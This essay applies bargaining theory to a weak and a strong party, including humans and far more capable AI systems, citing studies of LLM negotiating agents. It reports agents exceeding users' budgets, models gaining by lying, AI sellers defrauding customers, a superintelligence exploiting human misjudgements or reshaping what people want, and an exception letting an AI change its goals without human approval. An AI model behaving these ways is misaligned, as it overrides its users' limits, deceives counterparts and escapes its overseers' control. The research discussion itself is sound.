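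The first player may sincerely believe that 13 for themselves and 11 for Yudkowsky would be fair. Yudkowsky would refuse this too, because accepting would reward people for adopting standards that favour themselves. But he would accept 11 for the first player and 10 for himself. The first player then gets less than the 12 that Yudkowsky considers fair, and so gains nothing by insisting on a different standard. The first player can accept for the same reason, because Yudkowsky gets less than the 11 that the first player considers fair for him, and both do better than 8.

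His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair. Each party can prepare a list of fallback deals that get steadily worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and they can settle where their lists meet.

If S makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, W has no list to work through, but it can get the same effect by randomizing whether it accepts. Suppose a fair deal would give each side 10, and S proposes 15 for itself and 4 for W. If W accepts with a probability just under 2/3, S expects just under 10, so S would have done slightly better by proposing the fair deal. If S proposes 11 for itself and 9 for W, W can accept about 91 percent of the time. Parties whose standards of fairness differ only a little will therefore usually still reach a deal.

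In the valley, S has 60 without a deal and would gain 17.1 from W's fair division. If W accepts 13.3 percent, S gains 26.7. W should accept that offer with a probability just under 17.1/26.7, or 0.64, so that S expects to gain slightly less from it than from the division W considers fair.

| S's offer to W | S's gain if W accepts | W accepts with probability | W's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
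| 22.9% | 17.1 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 20% | 20.0 | just under 0.85 | 1.26 |
| 13.3% | 26.7 | just under 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 30.0 | just under 0.57 | 0.09 |

S expects to gain slightly less than 17.1 from any of the lower offers, so a stingier offer hurts W without helping S.

This policy leaves W worse off if S doesn't respond to it. Accepting an offer of 13.3 percent outright would gain W 0.65, while accepting it 64 percent of the time gains 0.42 on average, because W turns down a beneficial offer in the other 36 percent of cases. If S would otherwise offer 13.3 percent, the policy benefits W on average only if it has more than about a 17 percent chance of persuading S to offer 22.9 percent instead.

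### Leaving some of the land idle

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each party gets the payoff that the other thinks it deserves, which is 3.65 for W and 77.1 for S. W therefore farms 13.3 percent of the valley, S farms 77.1 percent, and they leave the disputed 9.6 percent idle. S does as well as it would under W's standard, and W gains 0.65 for certain instead of 0.42 on average.

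Another commenter objected that this gives S no reason to be generous. S gets 77.1 whether it considers 13.3 percent or 22.9 percent fair for W, so an S with even a slight preference for W doing badly would choose the lower figure. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making S lose a little with each step away from W's standard. A tiny penalty is enough if both sides predict each other well, but a party that communicates badly or makes mistakes needs a larger one.

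Armstrong acknowledged that his version also allows a new kind of threat. Each party's standard determines only what the other gets, so either can announce a harsher standard without lowering its own payoff. If W declared that 36 percent was its fair share, S's payoff would fall from 77.1 to 64, while W would still get 3.65. W could then offer to return to its old standard if S raised its own.

### When refusal gives W no protection

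W's policy can influence S's offer only if W commits to it and S knows about the commitment before choosing an offer. Once S has made the offer, accepting 13.3 percent is always better for W than refusing it, so S may doubt that W will refuse. S may also have committed to an offer first. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in which two systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If each can see the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before either sees the clash. Promising to back down when demands clash doesn't solve the problem, because the other side can exploit that promise by demanding more.

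W also has to see clearly what S is claiming. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a party that claims resources and another that observes the claim imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. In the model, conflict sometimes occurs even though both fully know each other's preferences, and it is more common when observation is noisier. If they meet repeatedly, the second party can deter aggressive claims when both see the signal it receives, but may be unable to when only it sees the signal. In the valley, public survey maps would help W more than private scouts, because S could check which claims W was refusing and why.

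Calculating the right probability requires knowing what S would gain, and S has a reason to mislead W about that gain. If S persuades W that S could farm 70 percent of the valley alone instead of 60, Nash's rule makes W's fair share 18.6 percent instead of 22.9. W would then accept the smaller share with certainty, and S would gain 4.3 percentage points by lying.

Yudkowsky warns that a penalty fails if the other side can get the same deal from someone else. If any of several weak neighbours could help S irrigate, S loses little when W refuses, and it loses nothing if one of them will accept whatever S offers. The neighbours can protect themselves only if enough of them refuse together.

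A more basic problem arises if S can take what W refuses to give. Suppose that after a refusal S can seize W's fields at no cost, leaving S with 69 and W with 0. W would have to accept the 13.3 percent offer with a probability just under 0.46 to make a fair offer better for S. If S made the lower offer anyway, W's expected payoff would be 1.7, less than the 3 it had before they met. If S can also force W's people to dig the irrigation channels, S can have the whole valley, and no pattern of refusals will make a fair offer better for S.

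Threats similarly increase what W stands to lose by refusing. When S can push W to −5 without hurting itself, Nash's rule gives W 5.5 percent of the valley. W can make this offer unprofitable for S by accepting it slightly less than half the time. But if S isn't deterred, W's expected payoff is −1.4, compared with 2.35 from accepting. Refusing this often is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 60 percent chance that S will drop the threat and offer 22.9 percent. The required chance is 17 percent when S leaves W alone after a refusal.

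Probabilistic refusal can therefore protect a weak party only to the extent that the party has something to withhold and can survive withholding it. A community that will starve without an agreement has the most to gain if S believes it will refuse, but also the most to lose if S doubts this and insists on its terms.

### Sets of outcomes that each party can accept

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes resistance to exploitation into the procedure mentioned earlier, which picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that every party counts as "fair". A party's fair set may include outcomes in which it exploits someone else.

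This works only if the sets overlap. Garrabrant ensures that they do by requiring that, whatever the others do, each party has some response that leaves it unexploited by its own standard. The set of these responses must also be convex and change in a suitably continuous way as the others change their actions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one combination of actions satisfies everyone.

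In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players would each get 1 if both always cooperated. Each thinks it should get 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. To discourage the other from demanding more, each insists that for every unit it falls below 1.1, the other must fall a tenth of a unit below 0.8. The best outcome that meets both conditions gives each player about 0.77, so they keep more than three quarters of what full cooperation would have given them despite their incompatible standards.

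Under the condition on responses, the standards a party can set again depend on its power. In the valley, W can set a standard under which S may not gain more than 17.1, because W can always refuse to irrigate and hold S to 60. If S can take the whole valley by force, W has no response that holds S below 100. Any standard that satisfies the condition must then count as unexploited some outcomes in which S takes everything. W may still consider such an outcome unjust, but the procedure cannot use that judgment.

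The procedure also fails to protect W if W expects too little. In another example, one player accepts as fair any outcome in which it cooperates, whatever the other does. The procedure then allows outcomes from full cooperation by both players to full exploitation of the first, and all of them are Pareto-optimal within the set that both accept. A people that has long lived under a stronger neighbour may have standards like this, and the procedure would then reproduce that inequality.

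### A value that ignores pure threats

In Nash's threat game, each party gains by threatening whatever would hurt the other more than itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post by Diffractor, explains that if you acquire a way to harm me at no loss to yourself, and I would pay $1,000 to avoid that harm, you can demand $500 for not using it. Parties therefore have a reason to keep inventing worse harms.

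Diffractor first considered returning to the equilibrium baseline, in which each party does what is best for itself. But a game can have many equilibria, and the post offers no principled way to choose among them. One commenter added that parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining to get a better equilibrium.

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, instead considers what each party could gain by moving first and then paying the other. Suppose W chooses an action and S plans the response that is best for S. W can pay S just enough to switch to the response that gives the two of them the largest total. W's "extractable surplus" is the most it can keep in this way, and S's is the same with the roles reversed. Each party then gets half of the largest possible total, plus half the difference between its own extractable surplus and the other's.

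In a year when there is nothing to irrigate, W and S from the earlier blockade example reach their largest total, 80, by leaving each other alone. W then gets 30 and S gets 50. If S blockades W, they get 5 and 45, and if W also destroys the channel, they get −5 and 25. Nash's threat game gives W 40 + (−5 − 25)/2, or 25, and S 55, so W pays S 5 to be left alone. The ROSE value depends instead on what each can extract by moving first, which is 30 for W, by farming, and 50 for S, by leaving W alone. S could extract only 45 by blockading, because the total would then be only 50 and W could get 5 without S's help. W's ROSE value is therefore 40 + (30 − 50)/2, or 30, and W would owe S nothing even if the blockade hurt W ten times as much.

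The ROSE value doesn't remove every advantage of being dangerous. If S could gain 10 from an action that leaves W 100 worse off, W would have to pay S 10 not to do it. A thief who really wants your property still gets paid, although a torturer who gains nothing from torture does not. S could charge W for leaving W's fields alone whenever S would profit from seizing them. Diffractor also found that some conditional threats still work, partly because it is hard to distinguish a threat to act badly unless paid from an offer to act well in return for payment.

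The same feature can work against a weak party. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and doesn't care whether he gives it to Alice or throws it away. The ROSE value gives him about a cent for it, however much Alice wants it. Similarly, if irrigating S's land cost W nothing and brought it no direct benefit, W would get almost nothing for its help, because the rule gives a party no credit for being able to refuse at no cost, just as it gives none for being able to do harm at no cost. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he buys the flour, when refusing would still save him money. W would also need to bargain before doing the work.

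When the parties can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE values, so they must also bargain over which one to use. Diffractor suggests applying the procedure again to that smaller disagreement and expects a few rounds to bring the parties close together, but has not proved this. Either way, W can use the ROSE value as a standard to defend, perhaps with the refusal policy above, but S still needs a reason to accept it over a value that rewards S's threats.

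### Making failure less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a different approach, safe Pareto improvements, in 2022. The parties keep their demands and ideas of fairness but change what happens when the demands clash, in a way that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they started with.

Suppose that a breakdown in bargaining over the valley now means war, which S would win nine times out of ten and which would ruin half the land. W's expected payoff from war is 0.7 and S's is 45. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will draw lots at the same odds and the winner will take the whole valley undamaged. W's expected payoff would then be 1 and S's would be 90.

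W and S can make this agreement without settling whether W deserves 13.3 or 22.9 percent, and it saves the land that war would have ruined. But it preserves the imbalance of power. If S has a nine-to-one advantage in war, it has the same advantage in the lottery. W's expected payoff is 1, much less than the 3 it had before S arrived.

The lottery also makes failure more attractive to S. When failure meant war, S preferred either proposal to failure, since its own was worth 86.7 to it and W's was worth 77.1. The lottery is worth 90 to S, so S would now rather let the talks fail than accept either proposal. W might therefore be worse off with the lottery, because it could have got at least 3.65 from an agreement. W should accept the lottery only if S can't use it as a reason to demand more.

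### The least that each side can secure

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, examines when each party would adopt such an improvement out of self-interest. The parties act through computer programs that can read each other's code, so one party's commitment can be conditional on a suitable commitment from the other.

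In one example, two people's AI assistants must choose the same time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. Each person might think that the other's assistant will probably ask for the slot its user prefers but give way to a program that never yields. Each then has a reason to submit a program that never yields, and if both do, they miss the meeting.

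DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the two sides can avoid this. Each program adds a set of fallback outcomes that it will accept if the original demands clash. The first person's program accepts outcomes that give the first person at least 1 and the second person exactly 1, which is the least the second person could get from any efficient outcome. The first person loses nothing by this, since the alternative is 0. It also gives the second person no reason to bargain harder, because conceding completely would have given them 1 anyway. If the second person's program does the same, the two sets overlap at 1 each, and the assistants meet in slot 3 at worst.

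The general guarantee, called the Pareto meet minimum, is each party's lowest payoff across all Pareto-efficient outcomes. Under the theorem's assumptions, each party prefers to use a program that helps secure at least those payoffs for both. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton apply this to mutually assured destruction in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation.

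Yudkowsky's procedure gives the same guarantee if everyone uses it, but Macé and colleagues note that he did not prove each party would want to use it. Their own result assumes that both parties know all the payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and choose their programs independently. It also assumes that each party is certain the other won't respond to a fallback offer by becoming more aggressive, and that each adds a fallback if doing so makes no difference to its expected payoff.

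The guarantee may give a weak party very little. In the valley, an agreement that gives S all the land is efficient, so the Pareto meet minimum gives W a payoff of 0. That helps W if the alternative is −5, but W gets 3 if S leaves it alone. The proof can't establish a better guarantee in general, because under some beliefs consistent with its assumptions, the parties would not agree to anything better than this minimum.

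### What could stop the parties from agreeing to this

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers may rule these improvements out by mistake. Its agenda gives three reasons a party might refuse one. The other side might agree to the improvement and then demand more, as S might with the lottery. The other side might refuse the improvement but still bargain harder because it knows the first party has accepted. Or each side might insist on a different improvement. W could demand a lottery at even odds while S accepted only nine to one, and they would have to bargain again under the threat of war.

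One answer to the first problem is "participation independence", which means that S makes the same demand whether or not W agrees to the lottery. This may not be enough, because S might demand 60 percent in either case only because it expected W to agree, and might have demanded 50 percent if it had known W would refuse. The agenda calls the stronger condition "foreknowledge independence", which means that S makes the demand it would have made with that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether parties need it. Without it, expecting the lottery could raise S's demand and make war more likely if W refused.

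W would also need to check what S would have done in a situation that never arose. W could learn this from a program's code, but usually not from a government's official statements. The Center on Long-Term Risk also points out a flaw in the published algorithm. The algorithm offers its fallback to anyone who uses the right kind of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by pushing harder. The organisation thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not formally confirmed it.

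Earlier commitments can also make an improvement impossible. One kind of safe Pareto improvement requires a party to adopt a "surrogate goal", which means caring about something harmless so that others will threaten that thing instead of what the party originally valued. A rule that sounds sensible, such as forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval, could prevent this. If a war cut the system off from its developers, it could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect them. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask.

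A surrogate goal could greatly reduce the harm W suffers from its policy of refusing some threats. Suppose W comes to care about a scarecrow and responds to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against its people and fields. W might have to give in very slightly more often when the scarecrow is threatened, so that S prefers to target it. S threatens to burn the scarecrow unless W accepts 5.5 percent of the valley, and W accepts slightly less than half the time, as before. When W refuses, S burns the scarecrow and W keeps its original fields. By W's original values, its expected payoff rises from −1.4 to 2.7, while S still gains nothing by making the threat instead of a fair offer.

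But W has to keep its side of the arrangement. By its original goals, accepting 5.5 percent is worth only 2.35, while losing the scarecrow leaves it with 3, so it would now rather refuse every time. If S suspects W will refuse, it will threaten the fields again. W can avoid the real harm only by continuing to give in as often as it would have if the harm were real.

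## Checking that the weaker side really gains

Suppose W farms 9 percent of the valley, for a payoff of 3, and signs an agreement that gives it 16 percent. Under the theory, W has gained. The signature supports that conclusion only if four things are true: W ranks outcomes consistently, as the expected-utility axioms require; the ranking reflects W's own interests; W's beliefs about what the agreement will bring are accurate; and W signs only when signing is better than refusing, given that ranking and those beliefs.

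Suppose the soil on W's new land will wash away, so that in a few years the 16 percent yields no more than 4 percent does now. W expects a payoff of 4 but ends up with 2 because it misjudged the offer. Or suppose S has spent years persuading W's people that farming is shameful, and they now gladly give up most of their fields. They understand the offer, but S has changed what they want. A party can also misreport its preferences to get a larger share. This distorts the division, but it doesn't make that party's own signature less reliable.

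### A market run by unequal agents

Misjudged offers are easiest to study when people let software bargain for them, because an experimenter can change the negotiator and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the other agents on the office messaging system, without consulting anyone.

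Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
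|---|---|---|
| Price when selling (44 items that each model sold once) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when selling (all 782 deals) | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying (all 782 deals) | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |

These differences are sizeable against a median price of $12, but they are imprecise. The p-values for all 782 deals imply 95 percent intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. Anthropic adds that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. In the most striking case, the same buyer bought the same broken bicycle for $38 from a Haiku agent and $65 from an Opus agent.

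The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so people may have had a mild preference that the survey was too small to detect.

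The experiment shows that a weaker agent gets a smaller share of the gain, but not that its user would have been better off staying out of the market. The participants were all volunteers at one firm, trading cheap items with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the gap between Opus and Haiku is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

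### How unequal negotiators divide the gain

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between nine models. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong negotiator and compared it with three weaker ones in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid 1.1 to about 2 percent more than a strong buyer. This difference was large relative to the discounts, since the strong buyer got only 6.1 percent off the retail price and the two weakest buyers got about 3 percent, or about half as much.

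Weak sellers accepted prices 6.9 to 14.1 percent lower. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes this as a loss of up to 14 percent in profit. The figures compare prices, so the loss of profit would be larger. If goods cost the seller 80 percent of the usual price, selling them for 14 percent less removes about 70 percent of the profit.

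Some agents also broke limits that their users had set. GPT-3.5 went over the buyer's budget in 6.3 percent of cases and the smaller Qwen model in 11.8 percent, while the other OpenAI models and both DeepSeek models stayed below 3 percent. In Stanford HAI's example, an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone agreed to pay $900. Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them early and then paid more than the retail price. Many of the budget violations came from trials in which the budget was deliberately too low for any sensible deal, so the agent only had to walk away. An agent's agreement to such a deal is not evidence that its user gained, because the user had already ruled the deal out.

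Newer models make this mistake less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times. The least capable tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 percent, and the top tier in none.

More capable models also created a larger total gain, but they did not always get a larger share of it. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Yet Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27 percent when it sold to top models from the other two companies. Liang and Xu therefore think Project Deal, which used models from a single company, gives too simple a picture. In their own experiment, the split depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be, much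 as Rubinstein's model of haggling predicts.

There is less evidence on people bargaining against models. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they negotiated only the price of a property, the students got 39.7 percent of the gain in 68 sessions. When they negotiated a job offer with several terms, they got 53.8 percent in 40 sessions, which is not significantly different from half. Having several issues may protect the weaker side, because it can give up what matters least to it. But the students had also just been coached for the second task, so the comparison can't show whether having more issues helped them.

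When the models bargained with each other, those that lied more than their opponents got slightly more, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Another model judged what counted as a lie.

### Trading with a superintelligence

Some people hope that humans and far more capable AI systems can live together through voluntary trade, without anyone first deciding what the systems should value. If either side can refuse, each trade should benefit both. Critics reply that humans make systematic mistakes, and that a superintelligence could look for trades where those mistakes favour it.

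Even small, unsystematic errors may be enough for the stronger party, S, to get the weaker party, W, to accept a deal that leaves it worse off. Suppose W's estimates of what offers are worth are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. S drafts 100 agreements, each of which would leave W with 2 instead of its present 3. W will overestimate about 2.3 percent of them by more than 1, so about two will look like improvements. If S can predict W's errors, it will offer one of those two. With 1,000 drafts, S can probably find one that looks better than 3 but is worth only 1.5. W judges offers as well as it would against an ordinary neighbour, but S shows it only offers that it overestimates.

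To protect W, someone must recognise which trades are good for W even when W disagrees. Critics argue that this requires a systematic account of human interests that also corrects human mistakes, and that anyone who had one would already have solved much of the problem of aligning AI with human values, which trade was supposed to make unnecessary to solve. The critics compare humans to orangutans, which have gained little from the voluntary exchange that made people rich.

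Defenders of voluntary cooperation reply that people have long dealt with institutions more powerful and better informed than themselves without agreeing on what is good for everyone. Constitutions divide power between bodies that check one another, and someone hiring an expert can compare candidates, pay by results and monitor the work. AI systems could fit into similar arrangements as many specialised agents with different aims, and people could use some of these agents to examine offers from the others.

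Competition seems to help the weaker side. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as with repairs or medical treatment. Customers in these markets nearly always kept more of the gain than human customers did in comparable experiments, because the AI sellers undercut each other. This was true even though fraud was common under some of the objectives the sellers were given.

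This reply is much less convincing when there is only one S and nobody to undercut it. Still, the critics overstate how well W must understand its own interests. W doesn't need a complete theory of them to refuse to pledge its seed grain or to sign anything it could not survive being wrong about. Rules like these will block some good trades, and S can search for harmful trades that they don't cover. The rules are better at limiting W's losses than at making sure it gains.

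### An adviser, a delay and a way out

An adviser as capable as S could examine offers for W. Even a less capable one helps if it makes different mistakes from W. In the example above, W fails to spot about one in 44 of the harmful drafts. If W has an adviser whose errors are just as large but independent, both miss only about one in 1,900. This advantage shrinks if the adviser learned from the same sources as W, and it may disappear if S built the adviser.

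W must also follow the advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with help from a model that outperformed people in simulations of the game. Access to the model's advice, which players could change or ignore, had no measurable effect on the total gain. When players could let the model act for them, the total gain rose by 8 percent of the maximum possible, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, 44 percent of players preferred to get advice and 19 percent preferred to delegate.

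Players often replaced the adviser's proposals with more conventional ones. The adviser also took about ten of the sixty seconds allowed for each turn, which may have discouraged them from using it. Everyone in a group had the same kind of help, so the experiment doesn't show how much an adviser would do for a weak party facing a strong one.

An adviser that W can't check creates much the same problem as S does. In the simulated repair and treatment markets, AI sellers cheated in nearly every case or in almost none, depending on the objective in their instructions. So W would need to know whose interests the adviser serves before relying on its ability.

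*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two other proposals for people with weak agents: a basic service available to everyone, and a credential system that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely. Credentials might protect someone buying a used bicycle, but W needs S to irrigate the valley and can't deal with an equal instead.

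A cooling-off period, during which W can withdraw after signing, helps if W signed under pressure. It does little if the soil will take five years to wash away, and it won't help someone who can't see the loss. Participants in Project Deal could compare the results of all four runs, and they still rated the weaker agent's deals as equally fair.

Reversible terms limit the harm from a mistake. If an agreement leaves W with 2 a year instead of 3, W loses 10 over ten years, but only 1 if it can leave after the first year. This works only if W notices the loss, S returns W's old fields, and the fields are still fertile. If W can leave at any time, S has less reason to fund irrigation channels that take years to pay off, so W may have to accept a smaller share in return for the right to leave.

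The parties can also test an agreement against W's own later judgement. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, propose that a negotiator and a software assistant examine the fairness of a deal together. They could ask whether each side's share matches its contribution, whether the shares are equal, and whether the needier side gets more. Either can point out a conflict between these principles and the negotiator's judgement, and the negotiator then decides what to revise. The method is only a proposal with a worked example, but it would give W a firmer judgement than its first reaction.

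### When S has changed what W wants

W's later judgement is a poor test of whether it gained if S has influenced that judgement. Suppose S spends a year persuading W's people that a title at S's court matters more than land. S then offers W 4 percent of the valley and a title. By W's old preferences, this offer is worth 2, less than the 3 W has now. By its new preferences, the title adds 3 and the offer is worth 5. W signs gladly and still approves ten years later.

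One safeguard is to require that an agreement be worth more than 3 by both sets of preferences. That would block the title, but also agreements that depend on changes W has good reason to welcome. For example, learning to read makes people value a library more, and they have good reason to welcome that change even if their teacher hoped to sell them books.

It seems better to ask how W's preferences changed. Would W have agreed to the campaign in advance if it had known S's purpose and methods? Would it keep its new preferences after learning about them? A party that had learned to read could probably answer yes to both questions, but one that S had flattered into giving up its fields might not.

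S may be able to influence these answers too. W can protect itself somewhat by writing down, before talks begin, what it would count as a loss, and by asking someone with no stake in the agreement to compare the final terms with that list. The interviews in Project Deal provided part of this protection by recording people's prices before any agent started bargaining. The list won't show whether a later change of mind is wise, but W can use it to notice the change and ask why it happened.

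### Why false reports pay

Nash's rule takes the parties' payoffs as inputs, so S can gain by overstating what it could farm alone, as in the previous section. W can do the same if a mediator has to rely on the parties' reports. The table shows W's share under Nash's rule when the mediator believes both parties' claims.

| | S truthfully claims 60% | S falsely claims 70% |
|---|---|---|
| W truthfully claims 9% | 22.9% | 18.6% |
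| W falsely claims 16% | 27.3% | 22.7% |

Each party does better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, they end up almost where they would have been if both had been honest, but they risk losing the agreement. If W claimed 35 percent while S claimed 70, the mediator would conclude that there was nothing to gain from cooperating.

W can also lie about its attitude to risk. Nash's rule gives cautious parties less, so if W claimed to value land in proportion to its area, as S does, its share would rise from 22.9 to 24.5 percent. Pretending to refuse a trade works in a similar way.

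Other rules have the same weakness. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) shows that under the egalitarian rule, a party gains by understating the value of what it receives and overstating the value of what goes to others. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that a party can gain by lying under Nash's rule even when every item is worth either 1 or 0 to each party, so that no one can exaggerate how strongly they want an item.

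*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) shows a limit on what voters can gain by lying when they divide a common budget by Nash's rule. If their utilities are concave, like W's, no voter can more than double its own utility by misreporting. But unlike W and S, these voters have no fallback to lie about.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) suggests that a mediator ask each party only in which direction it would like to move the proposed agreement. Exaggerating the strength of a preference then has no effect, though a party could presumably still lie about the direction. No mediator with only this information can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

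### When only one side can read the other

If S can find out what W could farm alone, but W can't check S in the same way, only S can still gain by lying. The programs in the previous section that read each other's code avoid this only because the checking goes both ways.

W can benefit from being unreadable even if it never lies. Suppose S makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and thinks W is equally likely to be able to farm 9 or 16 percent of the valley alone. An offer just above 9 percent would gain S 31, but W would accept it only half the time, so S can expect 15.5. W would always accept an offer just above 16 percent, which would gain S 24. S therefore makes the higher offer, and a W that could farm only 9 percent alone gets a payoff of about 4 instead of 3. If S knew that W could farm only 9 percent, it would offer just over that, and W's gain would almost vanish.

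Reading W can also make an agreement possible when the talks would otherwise fail. If S thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that W could farm 16 percent, it would offer just over 9 percent, and the talks would fail whenever W could in fact farm 16 percent. If S could read W, it would offer just over 16 percent in those cases, and the irrigation would go ahead, with nearly all of the gain going to S.

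Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, show that this kind of information can leak easily. They gave an AI buyer a description of a customer who wanted headphones, without stating a budget, and had it talk to an AI seller. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Across customers designed to have limits between $50 and $500, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the customer's limit, and it was off by $48 on average. Removing every personal detail from the transcripts barely changed the estimates, because the buyer's questions and hesitations still revealed the limit.

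Buyers that received an exact budget and an instruction to keep it secret leaked much less: the estimate rose by only 21 cents for every extra dollar of budget. So the seller can also learn what a person can afford from the richer description that lets an agent shop well for them. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular limit, which may have made the task easier than it would be with real customers. They did not test whether sellers would use the estimates to charge more.

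Alavi and Nozari suggest routing requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, or pooling many customers. These methods could work in a large market, but S has only one neighbour, so it knows whom it is dealing with. W would do better to insist that S open its records to a mediator they both trust before the talks begin. Even then, the mediator could check only the records that S chose to produce.

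## Finding out whether a far more capable AI has reason to agree

So far, S has needed W's help to irrigate 31 percent of the valley. Suppose S gradually learns to irrigate that land without W, and would still leave W's 9 percent alone if talks failed.

| What S can farm alone | Land that needs both parties | W's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 22.9% |
| 70% | 21% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 11% | 14.2% |
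| 90% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 91% | none | 9%, what it already had |

When S can farm 91 percent alone, W can gain a field only if S loses one, so S prefers no agreement to any that would make W better off than before.

If a breakdown would instead leave W with nothing and S still with 91, agreement is possible again, but Nash's rule gives W only 3 percent of the valley.

Now suppose S is an AI system far more capable than people. Before asking how to divide the gain, people need to know whether there is an agreement that leaves them no worse off than before AI and that the AI prefers to no agreement. If there isn't one, a better rule for dividing the gain won't help them.

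### How Mohseni sets up the bargain

Mohseni builds a model to test the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both regardless of what the AI values. He treats humanity and AI as two parties and makes no claim about what goes on inside an AI system. By an AI's preferences, he means only a summary of what it reliably does.

The parties divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. As with W's land, each additional bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s, so humans can reach that baseline with a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, they need 20 percent of the resources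 to match it.

The AI produces κ(1 − x) towards its own goal as long as humans get enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of this amount. Its payoff is a weighted average of its output and the human payoff.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Capability | What the AI produces from one unit of resources |
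| θ | Independence | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| δ | Cost of conflict | The fraction of their baseline that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| α | Alignment | The weight of the human payoff in the AI's own payoff |

If the parties fail to agree, humans could lose land, energy and materials even without a war, because the AI outcompetes them. The AI's fallback is what it would produce with all the resources and no human contribution. The agreement follows the asymmetric form of Nash's bargaining rule, in which a weight p represents advantages such as patience and speed.

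### What the AI would pay for human help

An AI that doesn't care about humans at all has α = 0. Alone, it produces κθ. If it gives humans a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x), so it prefers cooperation only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans benefit only if x is more than 1/s. An agreement can therefore benefit both only if θ is less than 1 − 1/s.

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out because it multiplies both what the AI gets alone and what it gets by cooperating. An AI a thousand times as capable would give up the same share in return for help, provided it depended on that help to the same degree. The table shows the case where humans need 20 percent.

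| AI's independence, θ | Largest share the AI would give up | Human payoff at that share (baseline 0.632) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.63 |
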